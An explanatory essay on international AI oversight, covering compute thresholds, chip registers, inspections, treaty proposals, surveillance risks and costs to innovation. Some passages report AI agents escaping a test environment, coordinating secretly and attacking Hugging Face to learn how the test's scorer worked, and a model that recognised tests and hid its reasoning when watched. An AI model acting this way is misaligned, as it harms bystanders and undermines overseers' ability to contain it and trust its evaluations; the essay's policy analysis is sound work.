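# International AI oversight and the risks of surveillance and lost innovation

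## What international AI oversight means and what it could intrude on

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which states jointly set, check or enforce rules on AI. It ranges from a scientific report that dozens of governments help to guide to a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into a data centre to watch which chips were running. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because misuse or failure of such a model in one country could do serious harm in others. Supporters want oversight to reduce that danger. Critics object that checking compliance would mean spying on states, firms or private individuals, or that the rules would slow useful work and protect the leading companies from competition. The strength of each objection depends on the form of oversight and on how these models are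 developed.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

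Training produces a file of numbers. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run or change. Running a trained model, called inference, needs the same kind of chip as training. It needs more of them than it used to, because many recent models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

The chips are specialised because the work consists of very many simple calculations, many of which can run at once. They sit together in large data centres because thousands of them have to exchange results continually over fast links, and they draw a lot of power.

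Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. The total is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

Such totals matter because lawmakers use them to set compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so it would cover the imaginary model above. The reporting requirement that the Biden administration introduced in October 2023 would not have covered that model, because its threshold was 10²⁶ operations. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reported that three or four systems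 existing at the time exceeded the European threshold and none exceeded the American one.

The case for regulating AI through compute is practical. Tens of thousands of advanced chips are hard to buy or use inconspicuously, easy to count, and possible for a government to withhold from a particular buyer. Data and algorithms are much harder to keep from people. The chips' supply chain also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

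Still, a compute threshold is a proxy for danger, so it can cover safe systems and miss dangerous ones. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rest on proxies, compares such rules to a speed limit. "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to enforce than "drive safely", but some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Heim and colleagues add that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold goes out of date.

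### Which issues need international rules

Cooperation between states is slow and expensive, and plenty of AI policy can stay national. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, propose four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- harm that crosses borders;
- regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move their work to wherever the rules are laxest;
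- uneven capacity, where some governments lack the means to oversee AI themselves;
- interoperability, the need for systems and rules to work together across borders.

They applied these factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The nine areas do not include a cap on training, which is the most contested proposal. The areas with strong benefits mostly involve less intrusive forms of oversight.

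### Forms of oversight, from least to most intrusive

Shared scientific assessment is the least intrusive form of international AI oversight. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations. Governments learn from it about the technology in general, but very little about one another or about any firm beyond what was already public.

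With incident reports, somebody has to admit that something went wrong. The recipient, which may be a rival government, learns of a particular failure or misuse and can infer a little about what the system was able to do. The sender still chooses what to include. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel of this kind in September 2026, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

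Common tests give governments results they can compare across named models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that every future frontier model must be tested for how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Governments would then learn how a particular company's model had scored. If the company runs the tests itself, governments have to rely on it to report the scores accurately. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the scores less reliable.

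In outside evaluations, specialists from a government institute or an independent auditor, rather than the developer, test the model. They get access to the model itself, perhaps before release, and learn what it can do and where its safeguards fail. Public access would not be enough because, as Baker and colleagues note, testing a company's public chatbot reveals nothing about models that the company uses only internally, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and doctor the answers.

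Chip registration covers hardware rather than models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key firms in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. The verifier would learn how many chips each state and company holds, and at which sites. A know-your-customer rule extends the idea to rented chips by requiring providers to identify their customers and report some of them. Banks developed the practice, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government apply it to compute. Officials would learn who rents computing power on a large scale.

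Data centre inspections give verifiers access to the building, where they could use cameras trained on the racks to confirm that nobody adds, removes or tampers with chips. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further and have states accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared sites. Foreign inspectors would learn how busy a site is and, depending on the method, what its chips are computing. For sensitive facilities, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access. This is a form of managed access, in which inspection rules let the host protect unrelated secrets while still showing compliance.

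Limits on training are the most intrusive form of oversight. A treaty might cap the compute used to train a model, or require developers to get approval before training, as four of the eight proposals do. The authority would then learn what a company or state intends to build and could refuse to allow it. The draft treaty would also require chips to stay switched off if inspectors cannot adequately verify how they are used.

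This ordering is rough, because it matters whom a measure exposes as well as how much. An outside evaluator may learn in detail how a model works. A chip register reveals nothing about that, but it reveals much more than an evaluation does about a country's industrial and perhaps military strength.

### Three kinds of surveillance

State surveillance means learning a state's secrets. If a country trained military and civilian models in the same building, an inspector who came to count chips would also learn the site's location, its capacity and some idea of how much computing power the armed forces have. Governments have refused such intrusions before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and when the parties reached agreements in the early 1970s, they monitored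 them from outside with satellites, seismographs and intelligence.

Monitoring AI companies can expose their trade secrets. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept the data passing between chips, to confirm that a data centre is running the program its operator declared. If badly designed or misused, such a device could also capture a model's weights. Anyone who copied them would get, at almost no expense, a product that cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

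Personal surveillance covers what individuals do with computers. For example, if a rule requires a widely used chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, the evidence of compliance is in users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. Some of those prompts will be about private matters, such as a divorce or a tumour.

Overseeing large customers does not require access to such records. Heim and colleagues argue that a know-your-customer rule limited to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. A cloud provider already knows how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic flows in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how this non-confidential information can indicate whether the customer is training a large model or running one. A government could therefore oversee these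 customers without reading anyone's messages, though it would still be closely monitoring a few dozen companies.

### Three costs to innovation

People who say that regulation would "slow AI" may have any of three losses in mind. One is slower progress in the most capable models. A cap on training or a long wait for approval would delay the next such model and whatever it might contribute to medicine or research.

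The slower spread of existing tools is a separate problem, and probably a more pressing one for many countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is likely below 10 per cent. This gap can widen when each country writes its own rules. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for shared technical standards, describes systems that count as low-risk in one jurisdiction and high-risk in another, so the same assessment is done twice. International rules might help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, and that common standards could reduce this problem.

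The remaining drawback is that fewer new companies would enter the market. Lawyers, tests and audits take up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. *Position* concedes that standards meant to promote safety may entrench market concentration and exclude smaller firms and firms from the Global South. Applying the rules only above a high compute threshold would spare most of these firms, but the rules would still burden a challenger just as it tried to catch up with the leaders.

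These harms can occur separately. A limit on the largest training runs might slow the development of the most advanced models without taking any existing product off sale. Elaborate testing requirements might barely affect the leading companies but keep new competitors out.

### Why checking is both necessary and dangerous

Most of the dispute over international oversight arises because a rule that nobody can check invites cheating, but checking it requires information or control that somebody can misuse.

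Treaty designers care so much about verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word, because states may not trust each other. Baker and colleagues reason that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because restraining itself alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage. They also warn that verification without adequate limits could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Some of the mechanisms under discussion would also block forbidden uses of a chip, and whoever controlled such a mechanism would have power over everyone who depended on the hardware. Oversight powers could also spread beyond the purpose or the people they were created for, a problem known as scope creep.

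Designers have two main ways to ease the conflict. One is to hide information from the inspector, for instance through confidential computing, in which hardware runs a program on data that the hardware's operator cannot read and attests which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews such methods and concludes that each sacrifices some strength of verification for privacy. The other is to inspect less. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, which keeps inspectors away from consumer hardware and small projects. This leaves smaller uses unchecked, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

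### The division between governments in late 2026

Governments had not agreed how far up this range to go. In September twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The United States rejects centralised international control, and in November President Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. China promotes governance centred on the United Nations and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Trump and Xi Jinping did agree in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but the only public account of the agreement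 came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and no written statement included it. That same week the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* noted, and announced a declaration with nine partners on securing the AI supply chain. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

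## The case for binding, verified international limits

Supporters of international limits on AI disagree about how strict the limits should be, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. A frontier model developed in one country can harm people in others.
2. A company or state that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, who may take less care.
3. Rivals will not trust one another's promises to slow down unless somebody can check them.
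4. States therefore need shared rules, with verification.

Few people dispute that the risks of AI cross national borders. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for backing international oversight. An AI system can attack a computer on another continent over the internet, so even careful national rules protect a country only partly.

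The claim about rivals rests on incentives. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), points out that every week a company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Companies can slow down alone for a short time. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. A pause of a year or more would be a far greater commercial sacrifice.

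States face the same problem, and whether verification would solve it depends on what they want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, describes a model of a race between two countries, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's result depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In some cases, both countries would rather pause together, and each races only because it fears that the other will. Inspection could remove that fear. In other cases, the leader would pause while the country behind sprinted to catch up, or both would race whatever the other did. Inspectors could then detect cheating, but the motive to cheat would remain. The bigger the winner's advantage, the fewer the cases in which an agreement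 is rational for both countries, so politicians make an agreement harder to reach when they say that whoever wins AI wins everything.

Promises need checking partly because developers may not know how safe a model is. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

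Someone could accept all of this and still reject a treaty, because the argument also assumes that the danger is large enough to justify one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. That is one expert's judgement, and no experiment could confirm it. The argument's conclusion is also vague, since "shared rules" might mean common tests or a cap on training. The case for a cap requires a much more pessimistic view of the risk.

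### What AI agents did in 2026

Until 2026, warnings about the danger relied mostly on forecasts. Then several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser) had broken into other organisations' computers.

The most serious case began as a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the program that scored the test worked. Hugging Face disclosed the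 break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic then found that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta made a similar admission, according to The Straits Times.

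These cases are good evidence that containment can fail, and at more than one leading company. They also weaken the claim that the market will correct such failures. Customers can abandon a product that harms them, but Hugging Face was a bystander, and customers' choices don't reflect its losses. The agents did the damage during testing, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

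The incidents are much weaker evidence for a treaty. All three developers are American, and the United States could regulate them on its own. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, made this objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and making developers liable. He thinks prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. The incidents support international rules only if laboratories elsewhere will soon have equally capable agents and American or European law will not reach those laboratories. That is plausible, but the incidents are not evidence for it.

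Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As the head of a company that builds such agents, he is well informed and has a commercial interest in how governments respond.

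### The leaders' call

The mildest of the three main proposals came from governments. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, which would include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
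- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The official list of that date has 22 names: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because the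 call was still open for signature. Britain, France, the United States and China were missing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). However, Britain agreed in November to work more closely with Norway on AI, including its international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

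Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal does not commit states to anything that strong. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and does not specify what states would do after meeting. Testing would become mandatory only if a government passed a law requiring it.

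The signatories argue that harm crosses borders and that promises need checking. They do not ask anyone to slow down, so they need not address whether a developer could safely do so alone. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who welcomed the call, had raised that problem a few days earlier when he warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported. A bolder open letter a year before, whose signatories included Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*.

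### Pacing the frontier

Employees of AI companies have made the argument about competition most directly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The think tank IFP describes it as an appeal to the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI, through international coordination. The signatories asked for the means to slow this research but not for an immediate slowdown. IFP recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification measures, so that an agreement would be possible if both governments came to want one.

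Amodei's essay followed in September. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to work. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

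According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would take the last step gradually, starting with narrow agreements such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed that legislation include such a speed limit.

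Amodei therefore accepts that a developer cannot safely slow down alone, but many supporters of a treaty would reject his proposal that the United States keep advanced chips from China and widen its lead over the next three to five years. He thinks this would give both sides more room to negotiate. The New Indian Express questions whether these aims are compatible. In the Leuven model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. Amodei also cites the SALT agreements of the Cold War as a precedent for his speed limit. Those agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions, so verifying the speed limit would require an instrument that does not yet exist.

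### The draft treaty against superintelligence

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at practically every mental task. MIRI's researchers believe building it before anyone knows how to control it could lead to human extinction, so they want to stop progress towards it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce four kinds of restriction.

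The first is a cap on compute. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, so it would rule out training many models that companies already sell, though people could keep using existing ones. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen well below the cap. A low cap also leaves a safety margin as training becomes more efficient.

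States would also have to register chips and keep them at declared sites. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common data centre chip. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier example, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. MIRI set the threshold this low because even a small cluster could, given time, do work that the treaty monitors.

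Inspectors would then continuously check how the registered chips were used, and any chips they could not verify would have to be switched off.

The restrictions on research go furthest. Parties would ban work that brings superintelligence closer and work that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train large models on scattered consumer hardware. Chip inspections can't detect a researcher's new idea, so the parties would have to rely on legal prohibitions and other sources of information, including whistleblowers.

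MIRI's case depends on every step of the shared argument, plus the belief that superintelligence would probably be disastrous whoever built it. Readers who share that belief may find the terms proportionate, but they look extreme to anyone who thinks the risk is modest or that careful developers can manage it. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

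### Why supporters consider the intrusion bearable

Supporters respond to concerns about surveillance by arguing that inspectors would need to watch only a few places. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover about 90 per cent of it. The same article refers to twelve leading AI companies. Their largest training runs need big data centres, which inspectors could watch without reading anyone's conversations with a chatbot.

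Ordinary users might barely notice limits on building more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours argues that governments could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could still use today's chatbots exactly as before. Close supervision of private firms also has a precedent in banking. Amodei notes that regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, alongside the employees.

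This defence is convincing for a rule that applies only near the frontier, but less so for MIRI's treaty. A limit of 16 chips would cover many university laboratories and medium-sized companies that have never trained a frontier model, and a ban on certain research has to be enforced against individual scientists. Stricter limits therefore require monitoring more people. Keeping the list of monitored sites short also doesn't protect the company and state secrets inside them.

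### The risk of secret state programmes

A flawed agreement might be worse than none. If a treaty stopped companies from training larger models, a government that expected the winner of the race to dominate the world could continue the work in a military programme. Outside evaluators would have no access to it, and no company could disclose an accident like the one at Hugging Face. States that complied would fall behind the one that cheated. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first reflects a similar fear.

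Verification is not yet good enough to dismiss this danger. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that the United States today could not be confident that China had stopped. He also considers a formal treaty a non-starter, because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people, and wants the enforcement tools ready by then.

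Supporters of limits can reply that a race already gives governments a reason to run secret programmes, and that without an agreement nobody has the right to look for them. A register would make large programmes harder to hide, because inspectors could compare the chips factories had produced with those at declared sites. States could also begin by banning only what they can detect. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests, because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

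The reply is strongest for a new programme that needs tens of thousands of newly made chips. It is weaker for chips that a state acquired before the register began, and weakest for research that needs few chips. A government that signed would be betting that rivals could not make much progress with what they had hidden.

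## The case that oversight would become surveillance

A government that doubts whether its rivals have declared all their chips will want inspectors to search more places. If dangerous research needs few chips, that government will also want someone to watch the researchers. Critics of international limits on AI expect this pressure to eventually turn a treaty about data centres into a system for policing people. They argue that a strict limit could not last without such policing, though few accuse supporters of wanting it.

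### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a civilisation might have to police everyone to survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

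Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions of people there would be enough of them to destroy many cities. A ban on physics research would not keep the secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

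His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
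- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom sees little promise in changing the third feature or in halting invention altogether. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and with some weapons a single willing user would be enough to cause disaster. That leaves the first two features, and changing them would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

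To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

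He does not recommend building it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. For example, he notes that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people who knew everything was on record might become bland and cautious. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, nobody might ever get the chance to try an alternative.

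Critics are most troubled by Bostrom's argument about timing. He argues that the natural compromise, building the surveillance system only once a black ball appears, could come too late, because construction would take years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. One option he discusses is to build the system early and leave most of its powers unused. He concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use those powers. A safeguard might be to design the system so that it works only when several independent parties give permission.

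The paper supports surveillance of individuals to control AI only if individuals or small groups become able to build dangerous systems. The imaginary bomb is dangerous because individuals could make it. Bostrom distinguishes such cases from ones in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something destructive. He gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example of the second kind, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody less careful. His remedy for this kind of problem is global governance, and he doubts that watching citizens would do much to solve it. Surveillance might even make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with firm control of their own populations.

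### Whether a surveillance state would be safer

Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, describes the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. Bostrom's defenders answer, correctly, that he analysed total surveillance without advocating it. But some critics make the stronger objection that total surveillance would be a bad policy even if preventing catastrophe were the only goal. If so, even the modest form of Bostrom's conclusion fails, because there is no reason to favour a measure that adds as much danger as it removes.

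The case starts from the record of governments, which have killed their own citizens in enormous numbers. A world government charged with preventing every catastrophe would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a motive to crush opponents and to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen them. It would also hold dangerous technology. Bostrom allows that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons after a ban in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal, and his panopticon relies on AI to interpret the recordings. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it well. Many states subsidise fossil fuels despite having full authority to stop.

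These critics would rather rely on defenses such as better vaccines and masks, which protect people against an engineered virus without anyone having to watch every laboratory. On this view, faster progress can even reduce the danger, because it shortens the time between discovering a threat and finding a remedy.

The weakness in this alternative is that a remedy, once discovered, still has to reach everyone who needs it. An attacker has to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people, preferably beforehand. AI agents that break into computers pose a similar problem, because one unrepaired machine may be enough for the attacker and defenders therefore have to repair them all. Relying on antidotes makes sense where protection is cheap and spreads quickly. Where it is expensive or slow, the critics have not shown that people would be safe without a surveillance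 state, although they have shown that such a state would be dangerous.

### How a pause could lead to policing

Applied to AI, the objection has two steps. The first is that a temporary pause in training more powerful models might never end. Legislators could make it permanent, keep extending it, or replace it with safety requirements that no developer can meet. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to keep nuclear plants running longer, and eventually closed every reactor in the country.

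A pause on AI might be especially hard to lift. Resuming might require proof that a new model is safe, which nobody currently knows how to provide, and models that recognise when they are being tested have made safety harder to prove. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years, developers could buy sixteen times as much with the same money after a decade, and ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Officials who feared that jump would also have a reason to extend the pause.

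Still, some moratoriums end. Biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety guidelines. A long ban also need not be oppressive. Germany did not become a police state when it closed its nuclear reactors, which are large, few and impossible to hide.

Critics argue that AI will not stay as easy to find as a reactor, because the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unregistered. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so it would need roughly 500 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶. But if better methods halved the compute required every year, then after nine years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about a year. Enforcers would then have to watch very small clusters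 or stop people from discovering the better methods, and the draft treaty provides for both. Banning such discoveries means policing what researchers write and say to one another, which most democracies treat as protected speech.

The annual halving is an illustrative assumption. If progress were a third as fast, the same change would take 27 years. The objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt than against the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Whether monitoring would have to reach individuals depends on how small and scattered the computers used for training can become.

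### Thierer's case against global control

Adam Thierer wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He asks whether any scheme of global control could work, and whether it might create existential risks of its own, perhaps bigger ones. He rejects global bans and mass surveillance as "unworkable and unwise".

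Thierer argues that proposals for central control of AI are unworkable because many countries would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He also considers them unwise because they could curtail innovation, limit liberties or provoke hostility between nations. As an example of how far enforcement might go, he cites a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. Thierer instead wants constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, along with informal norms that don't have to be enforced by treaty. He also argues that the United States should make sure it has the same capabilities as its adversaries.

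He still thinks some international accords could help against malicious uses, and that strict rules may be necessary for particular applications that pose serious risks. His one example is pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, so his opposition to surveillance sometimes leads him to favour regulating AI.

His first charge has held up well. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on talks and a general principle about military decisions, which resembles the communication he recommended more than the control he opposed. But the danger to liberty, his second charge, arises only if states agree to a global enforcer and the agreement works, which he considers unlikely.

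His alternative also looks weaker after the events of 2026, because communication helps people respond to a danger only once they have noticed it. OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and more dialogue between governments would not have helped it find out sooner. This is a reason for better monitoring inside companies, but hardly a reason to make everyone wear a freedom tag.

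### Who is actually proposing surveillance

Many supporters of limits object that nobody has proposed a global surveillance state. They want to count specialised chips and monitor a modest number of data centres, and they point to technical methods that could check the size of a training run without revealing the data or the model. This is a fair description of most current proposals. The leaders' September call would not require officials to watch private individuals.

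Critics reply that the privacy-preserving methods are still research projects. Engineers have designs, but they would have to solve open problems before a government could depend on these methods. A treaty signed now would have to rely on cruder inspection.

They also argue that the plan could become more invasive even if nobody intended that at the start. If developers learned to train large models on many ordinary computers connected over the internet, watching data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would then have to either let the agreement fail or extend it to more machines. Supporters now deny wanting surveillance, but they might accept it if faced with that choice.

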